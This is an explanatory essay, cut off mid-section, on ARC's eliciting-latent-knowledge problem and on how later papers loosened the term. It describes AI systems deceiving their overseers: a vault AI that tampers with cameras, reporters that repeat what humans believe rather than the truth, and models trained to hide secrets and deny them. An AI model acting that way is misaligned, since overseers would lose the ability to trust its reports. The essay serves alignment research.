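# Did loosening the meaning of "eliciting latent knowledge" help or harm alignment research?

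## The problem the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report truthfully what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check themselves. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The knowledge is called "latent" because the model learned it to do another job, such as predicting video, and its ordinary output may not reveal it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and Mark Xu were then the only two people at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

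ARC set a severe standard for solving its problem. A method fails if anyone can describe one plausible situation in which the model would still give a false answer that contradicts its latent knowledge. This is ELK in the strict sense. Researchers have since also used the phrase loosely, for almost any attempt to recover information that a model has but does not output. For example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies a language model that has learned to describe a secret word without ever using it. Whether the looser use helped or harmed alignment research depends partly on what ARC asked for and how far it allowed easier versions of the problem.

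### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and computer-controlled machinery that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they do not know how to operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI to run it.

One part of this AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge whether the outcomes in predicted videos are good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video gets the best rating. The owners only have to look at how the plan turns out, without understanding the plan itself.

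A predicted video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan involves tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The owners would notice this in a simple plan, but might miss it in a plan too complicated for any person to follow. Nothing in the search favours a plan that protects the diamond over one that only appears to.

More cameras would help up to a point, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. However, a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the cameras at once, and owners who keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against their own security system are in an unstable position. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report.

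ARC's alternative is to question the predictor itself. To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, because the tampering determines the picture, and in that sense it already "knows" about it. If the owners could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, they could discard every plan for which the answer is no, without working out how the theft would happen.

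### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is the component that answers such questions. In the simplest version, developers attach it to the predictor as an extra output, so that it can use the predictor's internal state. They train it on questions that people can answer with confidence, because people would label many of the hard cases wrongly. For instance, they can let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough to spot. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will still do so when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

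To examine this hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing to it. Given some observations, one can infer probable values for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each position in space. The human net is much coarser, with something like a single variable for the diamond's location, which takes values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

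There are then two ways to answer a question. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into the human variables. In the example, it searches the positions in space for the diamond and looks up which human category covers that place. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

In situation *x*, the predictor has internal state *z*(*x*), and a person would see the video and actions *v*(*x*). The direct translator computes *f*(*z*(*x*)), and the human simulator computes *h*(*v*(*x*)). In every training situation, the people who supply the labels can tell what happened, so *f*(*z*(*x*)) and *h*(*v*(*x*)) both equal the label. Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the answers are from the labels, so both reporters have the same loss. Their answers differ only where appearances mislead people.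 After a perfect theft, the direct translator answers "stolen" and the human simulator answers "safe", but training never penalises the human simulator because the developers have no reliable labels for such cases.

It is therefore unclear whether gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model to lower its loss, would produce the honest reporter or the human simulator. Errors in the labels favour the human simulator, which copies the labeller's mistakes and so scores better than an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they saw several plausible ways to reduce errors, whereas the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a retelling for general readers, uses a chatbot instead of the vault to explain that training on an answer key with no mistakes still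 gives the system no reason to prefer the truth to whatever the questioner believes. Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later formalised the point and concluded that perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee honesty.

### Builder and breaker

ARC works on the problem through a kind of game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder states what reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then object that the breaker's world is implausible and ask for more detail. The breaker has to find another world if the objection succeeds; otherwise the builder has to find another strategy. The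 world need not be likely. No real network is a tidy Bayes net, for instance, but some predictor could reason like one at least some of the time, so Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy that fails in that case.

One of their proposals tries to use better labels to make training distinguish between the reporters. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, checks those, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. Training now penalises a reporter that simulates the observer, because its answer is wrong, while the direct translator answers correctly.

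In reply, the breaker imagines a better simulator. This reporter still reasons entirely within the human picture of the world, but much more thoroughly than any one person, so in effect it checks all hundred weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has recognised the trick. The direct translator would also match them only in those cases, so the two reporters again fit the labels equally well. Later the vault's AI comes across an attack that relies on a fact about transistors unknown to any human, which allows memory to be corrupted under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the attack, but the improved simulator would not.

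The natural fix is to teach people about transistors. In the next round, AI assistants help the operator do science, run experiments and learn new concepts, so that the labels reflect a richer understanding. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent may produce some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any process a person can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take far fewer resources than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the assistants' resources are limited, people may never come to understand what the model knows.

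The builder then turns to a speculative technique, imitative generalization, which would search directly for the change to people's own Bayes net that most improves their predictions. But the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to tell whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

This is *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts a model uses and those people use, which makes translation hard. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, presents mapping between the two as the core difficulty. In the standard illustration, people think in terms of solid objects and an AI thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find that picture useful but do not expect it to come true. They worry more about messy mismatches, where parts of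 the model's reasoning have no short description in human terms, and they credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with taking an interest in the problem long before they did. The tie between the two reporters does not depend on a mismatch, but a mismatch blocks several ways of breaking the tie.

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the dictionary is short, penalising complexity during training ought to favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. With a severe enough mismatch, the dictionary becomes longer than the model of human reasoning, and the penalty favours the human simulator. A penalty for computing time can fail in much the same way.

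A more ingenious proposal penalises a reporter for relying on things that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, after it has computed the theft. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, and who will go through with the theft only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the robber will rig the camera, it has settled what people will believe but not whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter penalised for using later computations can stop there and answer "safe".

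Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to every strategy they worked through in full, but they were not discouraged. Several of the penalties seemed to them to expose weak points in the counterexamples, and they were no longer sure that they faced a fundamental obstacle rather than a long series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

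### What would have counted as a solution

The formal statement begins with an ordinary model *M* trained on some task. A solution consists of a modified model *M*⁺ and a modified training procedure. *M*⁺ must do everything that *M* does and also answer questions in natural language. It must perform about as well as *M* on the original task, run in about the same time, and take a similar amount of computation to train. Above all, it must never give one answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another is better.

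ARC wanted an honest system to cost only slightly more than a dishonest one, ideally by a shrinking fraction as models grow, because otherwise developers would have an economic reason to skip it. This limit rules out having people study the predictor until they understand it. Christiano and colleagues accept that people with full access to the predictor's workings might find the right translation in a few years, but they do not expect anyone to have that much time.

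ARC does not define knowledge, but it lists signs of knowledge that a breaker can point to. The question should be about something concrete in the world, and the right and wrong answers should be very different. The model should understand the words well enough to predict how people use them, and its computation should contain a feature that tracks the truth and helps it do its task well. If all these signs are present and the answer is still false, ARC counts it as a failure, though human judgement has the final say. One reasonable objection is that nobody can tell clearly when a problem with an undefined central term has been solved. ARC replies that every existing approach fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. That reply is fair, but it makes the standard much easier to apply to failures than to successes, because a success would be a strategy that nobody had managed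 to break despite trying hard.

Christiano and colleagues ask only for what they call narrow elicitation, which covers straightforward questions that already make sense to the person asking them. If people believe that bad air causes influenza, the model need not teach them about viruses. But if a video appears to show people alive and well, the model must distinguish the case in which they are from cases in which they are actors or the signal does not come from the camera. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach listed on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano argued that success in only the most straightforward cases would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. ARC thus narrowed the questions a great deal without narrowing the range of models and situations in which the answers had to be honest.

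### Why ARC chose the worst case

Engineers usually judge a method by how often it works on the cases they have. ARC set a harsher test, that an alignment method should work whatever the model learns, mainly because there might be no time to replace one that failed. A method that works for systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after systems become more capable, for example because it relies on people being able to notice when the system misbehaves. If progress is fast, there may be no time to devise another. There may also be little warning, since the failure need not occur in weaker models. A method that passed ARC's test would remove the dependence on luck.

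Another reason to work on paper is that researchers can try out many training strategies in the time it takes to implement one. Simple imaginary predictors are also easier to reason about than real networks, and researchers can use them to study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. Christiano and colleagues knew that many machine-learning researchers distrusted alignment theory because it lacked experimental feedback, and they shared many of those concerns. They thought the game provided a substitute for this feedback, somewhat as proof does in mathematics, because either player can require the other to be more precise. Christiano's 2021 post *My research methodology*, cited in a footnote, describes essentially the same approach.

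The argument from timing assumes that dishonest reporting will appear first in mild forms, in systems that people can still check. If so, experiments will catch it and the worst case becomes much less of a priority. Christiano and colleagues did not rule this out. They saw a real possibility that ELK would prove easy in practice, with the simple baseline generalising as hoped. They saw another that people could get by with weaker AI systems, whose work they can break into checkable pieces, and use those systems to finish the job. But they did not want to rely on either possibility. They also thought that even a failed search for a worst-case solution would teach experimenters what to measure and which failures to watch for.

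### Experiments, easier versions and probes

ARC saw experiments as part of the work on the problem. The game was meant to end with a strategy that appeared to work on paper and was ready for testing, and Christiano and colleagues expected the move from Bayes nets to messier systems to involve experiments at some stage. They also said that some of the simplest approaches were largely unexplored and would probably play a role in any practical attempt.

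An appendix to the report describes what ARC's researchers would do if they had a powerful AI and very little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, with different penalties, data and architectures, and reject any plan for which even one reporter reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later, they reasoned, has most likely become something like a human simulator. So when reporters disagree, they would take seriously an alarming answer that people would not have reached on their own, even if only one reporter gave it. Given more time, they would run experiments to find out when each method works, including trials with deliberately weakened training data. They thought this mixture of methods could plausibly cope with ontology mismatch in practice, but expected that it would almost certainly break down for large models that carry out their own optimisation.

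Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* makes a more direct case for experiments on existing systems. The experiments would test whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they cannot. Christiano thought they could reveal a lot about this, called them very valuable, suggested translation as a test bed and invited others to take up the work. On this evidence, researchers who test elicitation on current models are doing work that ARC's founder asked for. The strict sense matters when they interpret the results, because a method with a high average score still falls short in that sense if a breaker can describe a plausible case where it fails.

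Much of this experimental work uses a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. Suppose they have several hundred sentences labeled true or false. They run the model on each sentence and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, **a**. They then fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that σ(**w**·**a** + *b*) is near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones, where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This does not change the model. Researchers can then use the probe's output on a new sentence to estimate whether the model represents that sentence as true.

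A probe is thus a very simple reporter, and it too may report what a person would think instead of what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues consider the easiest case for reading a model's knowledge directly, in which a single unit represents the presence of the diamond. Inspection by hand could find that unit, as could training with a preference for simple answers. But another unit might represent whether a *person would think* the diamond is present, and the two would agree on data that people have labelled correctly. The hard cases are those where the concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, perhaps more complicated than the model itself. A reporter could then easily construct the structure its trainers are looking for instead of finding it in the model.

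### The 2022 prize

Early in 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for training strategies submitted by 15 February. To earn $5,000, an entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had published, so that a breaker would need to add something new to the imagined world to defeat it. The entry did not have to solve the problem. The top prize was for ideas that ARC had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. Later entries also had to survive any new counterexample ARC posted in the comments.

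The counterexamples show how demanding the strict sense had become. Entrants had to allow for a predictor whose Bayes net is arbitrarily larger than the human one but has a shorter description, as when simple physical laws govern an enormous number of atoms. They also had to allow for tampering that nothing done afterwards can reveal, because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera's view. ARC advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that a successful strategy would most likely have to reward or penalise the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

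ARC retroactively paid four people for their proposals: David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000. In the first round of the contest itself, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. These awards recognised progress within the game. ARC had already published counterexamples to several early proposals, and its announcement of the contest described the worst case as unsolved, with a known failure for every strategy it had thought of.

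The contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a January 2022 post that encouraged readers to enter. ARC said it wanted, more broadly, to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it invited even basic questions. ARC continued to use the same example of a diamond in a vault in its own research. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up, discusses how to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

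## Which conditions were dropped as the term spread

Christiano and colleagues used the name in two ways from the start. "ELK" meant the general problem of getting at what a model has learned through gradient descent, and "worst-case ELK" meant doing this no matter how training has shaped the model's reasoning. Later papers mostly use "ELK", which does not show how much of the worst-case problem they address. Researchers can keep, weaken or drop each condition of the worst-case problem separately, so one can compare a paper with the original by checking each condition in turn.

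### The five conditions

One condition sets the standard of success by requiring a method to work in every plausible case. The other four describe the situation in which the method has to work.

ARC's first condition was that the model knows facts that people can understand but cannot check. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain determine which number he picks when Alice asks him for a random one. Christiano and colleagues would accept a model that attributes his choice to chance, since people expect no further explanation. But if a machine has replaced part of Bob's brain and makes him say "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, the model must not report that he is repeating what he learned at school. People understand that claim but may be unable to discover that it is false.

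So nobody can supply correct labels for the hard cases. Even in the easy cases, ARC allowed for few mistakes. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 training examples, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000.

The reporter could also learn to simulate a human. This can happen only if saying what people would believe scores well in training.

Lastly, the model's concepts may differ from people's. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as fields in constant flux. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI's description may contain nothing that corresponds to a lasting chair, but it should still say yes, unless someone has swapped the chair for an identical one. ARC did not know whether such mismatches made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

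Dropping one of these conditions can remove another. If people can check the answers to a study's questions, they can also label them, and a human simulator, meaning a reporter that repeats what uninformed people believe, would then do badly in training. Such a study therefore tends not to have the human simulator problem either. An ontology mismatch can occur whether or not people can check the answers.

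No experiment can fully keep all the conditions, because someone has to know the right answers to score a method. At best, an experimenter can hide those answers from the method or use a weaker model in place of the human overseer. In the table below, a condition is "weakened" if a study uses such an approximation, and "dropped" if a method could do well in the study without facing the difficulty that the condition poses.

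### Two studies of models that keep secrets

In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and Emil Ryd led two studies of language models that use a piece of knowledge without stating it. Only the earlier one has "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title.

That study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, borrows from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. The researchers had a stronger model write short conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word such as "dance", and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. They checked that the word never appeared, then trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on these conversations. To produce good hints, the model has to infer the word, and because the assistant in the conversations never says it, the model learns not to say it either. The researchers repeated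 this with different words to produce 20 models.

The researchers tried to recover each word from only the model's output by asking for it directly, trying trick prompts, beginning the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", or giving the hints to another language model to guess from. Other methods used the model's internal activations. The *logit lens* converts the activations at a middle layer into the probabilities the model would give each word if it stopped computing there. The researchers averaged these probabilities over a whole reply, excluded any word the model had written, and took the most probable of the rest. They also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

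The main score counts a model as solved if at least one of ten attempts produces the word. Asking directly solved none of the 20 models. The logit lens solved 35%, or 75% with five words per attempt. The model that guessed from the hints solved 95%.

This scoring is almost the reverse of ARC's, since one success in ten attempts is enough here, while a single failure defeats a method in ARC's game. That makes sense for someone looking for a secret, who can check a short list of candidates, but it assumes that people will recognise the right answer when they see it. The guessing model's 95% is more revealing, because it beats every method that reads activations. The model does what a human reader of the hints would do, so it corresponds to ARC's human simulator. An outsider's best guess usually matches what the model knows, which leaves little room for the failure that worried ARC. The researchers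 put little weight on this result because they doubt that guessing would work on a model that was hiding an objective. They also needed the answers before scoring, because they identified by hand which autoencoder features corresponded to the secret words.

In the later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained new Taboo models and added two families of models with other kinds of secret. Models in the first family receive an ordinary question with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. They follow the instruction, for example to reply in Polish, but will not reveal it. Models in the second family answer personal questions as though the user were a woman, or in some versions a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Their training set had 500 questions, on topics such as health, where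 the user's gender matters to the reply but the text never states it. All the training sets also included attempts to extract the secret, to teach the models to resist them.

Before trying to recover the secrets, the researchers checked that the models knew them. For example, they asked the Taboo models to give hints about any word, to see whether the models would choose the trained one. The models did about as well on such tests as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt. The tests offer a practical way to determine whether a model knows what it fails to report, which ARC had left to human judgement.

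A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was told what sort of secret to look for and was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of an elicitation method. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the coded instruction, for which another model judged how close the best guess came. Cywiński and colleagues scored each method by how much it improved the auditor's results. For the coded instructions, they deliberately chose an auditor that could not read Base64, which partly preserves ARC's gap between what the model knows and what its overseer can check.

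The most effective methods started the model's reply for it or had it write the user's next line. Using them, the auditor found the coded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations helped less when someone asked for the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using the secret, which often left little trace of it in the activations. The SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, has to work out the tampering to make its forecast.

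According to a footnote in the later study, the Taboo and gender models in a previous draft had trained without any unrelated conversations, and methods that read activations had worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat. The models in the earlier study trained on the game alone, so the same flaw may have inflated its results for the logit lens.

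The earlier study cites ARC's report once, for suggesting ways to draw out hidden knowledge, and is presented as a way to test how well such methods work. The later study does not cite the report and calls its subject "secret elicitation", which describes both studies more exactly than "eliciting latent knowledge" does.

### What each work kept

The phrase began to spread before these studies. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth-like direction in a model's activations without labels. The title shares the words "latent knowledge" with ARC's phrase, and other writers connected the paper to ELK. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, posted on the forum LessWrong, introduces CCS through ELK, which it describes as identifying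 what an AI knows when its output serves some other purpose. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a video model, calls ELK a "field" and cites Burns and colleagues for it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) studies models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. It defines ELK as finding patterns in a network's activations that track the truth, especially where people cannot easily verify it. This definition keeps ARC's hard cases but requires reading activations, whereas ARC had left the method open. The paper comes from EleutherAI, a research group whose project page on ELK credits ARC with identifying the problem.

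*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, does not have "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title, but Friedl and colleagues count it as a benchmark for ELK. It addresses how to tell whether good measurements reflect a good outcome or only tampering. This is similar to the problem the SmartVault's owners face.

Three papers from 2026 have "eliciting latent knowledge" in their titles. Friedl and colleagues aim to make ARC's own problem precise. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for the internal features behind a correct answer and amplify them. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) build test models that find flaws in computer code but do not report those that a weaker overseer would miss.

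| Work | Link to ARC's problem | Every plausible case | Knowledge beyond checking | No labels for hard cases | Possible human simulator | Possible ontology mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS (2022) | Later writers connect them | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped |
| *Quirky Language Models* (2023) | Phrase in title | Dropped | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped |
| Measurement tampering (2023) | Later writers connect them | Dropped | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped |
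| *Towards eliciting latent knowledge* (2025) | Phrase in title; cites ARC as motivation | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cywiński and colleagues (2025) | Uses its own name; does not cite ARC's report | Dropped | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped |
| Park and colleagues (2026) | Phrase in title; credits the problem to others | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
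| Friedl and colleagues (2026) | Phrase in title; formalises ARC's problem | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Finke and colleagues (2026) | Phrase in title; cites ARC for the problem | Dropped | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped |

Some of these marks are debatable, particularly in the human simulator column. In the quirky models, Bob's mistakes stand in for human error, so a probe could learn to report what Bob would say instead of what is true. In the tampering benchmark, a detector could repeat the measurements. Both setups simplify ARC's contrast between two reporters and keep a wrong answer that looks right from the outside, so "weakened" seems fairer than "dropped".

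The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" in a paper's title is a poor guide to what the paper tests. The tampering benchmark doesn't have the phrase in its title, but it is closer to the SmartVault than the Taboo study or *MechELK*, which both do. The experiments differ mostly in the table's middle columns. They all drop the requirement that a method succeed in every plausible case, and none requires a method to handle an ontology mismatch.

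The last column describes the tests, not the models' internals. Christiano and colleagues thought that mismatches might already exist in the language models of 2021. But people and models can both name a secret word or a catalogued type of software flaw, so a method can succeed on such questions whether or not the rest of the model's thinking is alien to people.

### Open relaxation, a changed problem and ordinary words

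Researchers can relax a condition openly, and Friedl and colleagues do so with ontology mismatch. They describe the world with a causal model, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and they give the AI a causal model of its own. Some variables are latent for the developers, who cannot observe them, so feedback in training cannot depend on them directly. An honest answer to a question about a variable *Y* is the value *y* that the AI itself considers most probable:

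Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′.

Here *o* is what the AI observes when it answers, and Pr_A is probability according to the AI's own model. The definition makes sense only if that model contains *Y*, so Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model and the true one have the same variables. They note that this sets aside ontology mismatch, list it as a limitation, and ask what an honest answer would be when the question is about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

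Assuming that the AI shares people's concepts does little to weaken their main result, that perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty, because a strategy that can fail under this assumption also fails in the worst case. The result covers training strategies that look only at behaviour and do not favour one capable AI over another. They prove a stronger result for imperfect feedback: if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will simulate the evaluator. A positive result under the same assumption would be worth less, because a method that works with shared concepts might fail without them. Christiano and colleagues were similarly sceptical of research that assumes away one of two problems, ontology mismatch or models that carry out their own optimisation, to concentrate on the other, because such research could miss the real difficulty.

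*MechELK* uses the name ELK for what is now a different problem. Park and colleagues do not cite ARC's report, and they credit the quirky-models paper with introducing both ELK, which came from ARC, and CCS, which came from Burns and colleagues. By their definition, a model has latent knowledge of a correct answer when it outputs something else, but some weighted sum of its activations at some layer is higher for the correct answer than for every alternative. The weights may differ from one question to the next. In their example, there are four possible answers and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. With that many weights, some choice of them will almost always give the highest sum to any given answer, including a wrong one. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that a model has latent knowledge of the correct answer to nearly every question it gets wrong.

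Their procedure also requires the correct answer as an input. It first compares the model's activations for the correct answer with those for the wrong ones, then selects features that make the correct answer more probable. The owners of the SmartVault could not use it to find out whether the diamond was still there, because they would already need to know. It may still be useful for studying how a model stores facts, but it does not elicit knowledge that the model's overseers lack.

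Finke and colleagues make a smaller change. They define ELK as extracting information from a misaligned model that knows more than its overseer, and they start with a model that deliberately withholds what it knows. ARC's questions were about the outside world, and its counterexamples did not depend on whether the AI was trying to deceive anyone. The version from Finke and colleagues still has an overseer who knows less than the model, and a worst-case solution to ARC's problem ought to cover it. However, a technique that extracts what a model is withholding might not fix a reporter that has learned to say what people believe.

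Other papers mention ARC's problem only as background. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, then presents its own method. The method trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later behave as an ideal evaluator would want. In ARC's terms, this could produce honest answers, but it could also produce an unusually well-informed human simulator if the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is a very careful person who still lacks some of the model's concepts.

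Alignment researchers also broadened the term among themselves. The Alignment Forum's ELK tag includes a post titled "Goal-misgeneralization is ELK-hard", which treats ELK as a measure of difficulty. It also includes posts on how unbalanced labels affect CCS and how language models represent human wellbeing. A tag only has to help readers find related work, so its breadth doesn't necessarily mean that anyone confused the problems.

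Some papers use the words in their ordinary sense, with no reference to ARC. *BC Protocol* (2026) discusses "knowledge elicitation" from human experts, a practice that developed with the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. These programs applied if-then rules, which engineers obtained by interviewing specialists, having them think aloud as they worked, or going back over decisions they had made under pressure. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) is about choosing questions that reveal something one cannot observe directly, such as which parts of a subject a student has mastered. In both papers a person has the knowledge and the resemblance to ARC's phrase is coincidental, so they are not evidence that ARC's term has lost its meaning.

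### Names for the easier versions

In ARC's 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues already had names for parts of the problem. Besides "worst-case" and "narrow" ELK, they used "ontology identification" for the special case in which the model reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so that the main task is to find the correspondence. Narrow ELK limits the questions and ontology identification limits the kind of model, but neither lowers the standard of success, so "narrow ELK" does not refer to the easier problems that came later.

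Neither "average-case ELK" nor "empirical ELK" appears to have become an established name, although both may turn up in conversation or forum comments. The first would be the obvious counterpart to "worst-case ELK", and the second would suit work with existing models. Researchers tend to describe their work instead. Finke and colleagues want to "study ELK empirically", and Friedl and colleagues hope for benchmarks that can test "empirical solution proposals". In 2021, ARC contrasted its worst-case approach with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand how networks compute their outputs. It noted that interpretability researchers usually studied how current systems store knowledge and hoped to scale up from there.

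"Empirical" and "average-case" mean different things. Experiments can contribute to the worst-case problem by searching for the one situation that breaks a method, and a theorist can prove that a method usually works. The strict and loose senses differ in the standard a method has to meet, and calling work "empirical" doesn't specify that standard.

On its website, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the goal of ELK, "roughly speaking", as getting models to answer straightforward questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous. Someone who had read only that summary could reasonably apply the name to almost any of the experiments in the table. "Secret elicitation" and "measurement tampering" are more precise terms because they describe what a study tests, but if they replace "ELK", a reader who searches for ELK may miss the tampering benchmark.

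## What success on ordinary cases shows about the worst case

The strict and loose senses of ELK set different standards, and both fit in the same notation. Let *M* be a predictor, *s* a situation and *q* a question. Where *M* knows the answer, call that answer *a*(*M*, *s*, *q*). Once a training strategy has produced a reporter for *M*, call the reporter's answer *r*(*M*, *s*, *q*). The strategy meets the worst-case standard if

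*r*(*M*, *s*, *q*) = *a*(*M*, *s*, *q*) for every plausible *M*, and for every *s* and *q* where *M* knows the answer.

For the average-case standard, someone first has to choose a distribution *D* of models, situations and questions, and an error rate ε that they can accept. The strategy meets this standard if, for a case drawn at random from *D*,

Pr[*r*(*M*, *s*, *q*) = *a*(*M*, *s*, *q*)] ≥ 1 − ε.

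A strategy that meets the worst-case standard also meets the average-case one with ε = 0, as long as *D* contains only plausible models and questions they know the answers to. The reverse does not hold. An error rate of 1% does not show which cases go wrong, and even a strategy that makes no errors on *D* may still fail every time on a plausible model that *D* leaves out.

### A thousand vault scenes

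Suppose developers test two reporters on 1,000 scenes from the SmartVault, asking each time whether the diamond is still there. In 980 scenes, people who watch the video answer correctly. In the other 20, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the sensors, and people say the diamond is still there. The predictor's internal state correctly represents what happened in all 1,000 scenes.

| Reporter | Score against the truth | Score against human labels | Correct on the 20 tampered scenes |
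|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 98% | 20 |
| Human simulator | 98% | 100% | 0 |

The human simulator passes an average-case test with ε = 0.05 and fails one with ε = 0.01. Its score depends on how common tampering is. If only 2 scenes in 10,000 involved tampering, it would score 99.98%, and if half of them did, it would score 50%. Developers who have only human labels would not notice a problem at any of these rates. They would prefer the human simulator, because the honest reporter appears to make 20 mistakes when judged by those labels.

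An experimenter who staged the tampering herself knows the true answers for those 20 scenes. If she keeps them out of training and uses them only for scoring, a reporter that gets all 20 right must be doing something other than simulating a human, because a human simulator gets them all wrong. But at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on tampering of the same kind. A perfect score on all 1,000 scenes would lower the limit for the whole mixture to about 0.3%. Both limits apply only to new scenes drawn in the same way as the old ones.

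She could instead train on the true answers, which would penalise the human simulator. But as in the example of the camera with a hundred weaknesses, a simulator of a better-informed person could match all her labels, so both reporters would score 1,000 out of 1,000.

Her labels also record what is true, whereas the goal of ELK is to find out what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that an operator's trick may sometimes fool the AI too. If that happened in three of the 20 scenes, the direct translator would score only 99.7% against her labels, even though it reported the predictor's knowledge perfectly.

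### When a failure counts

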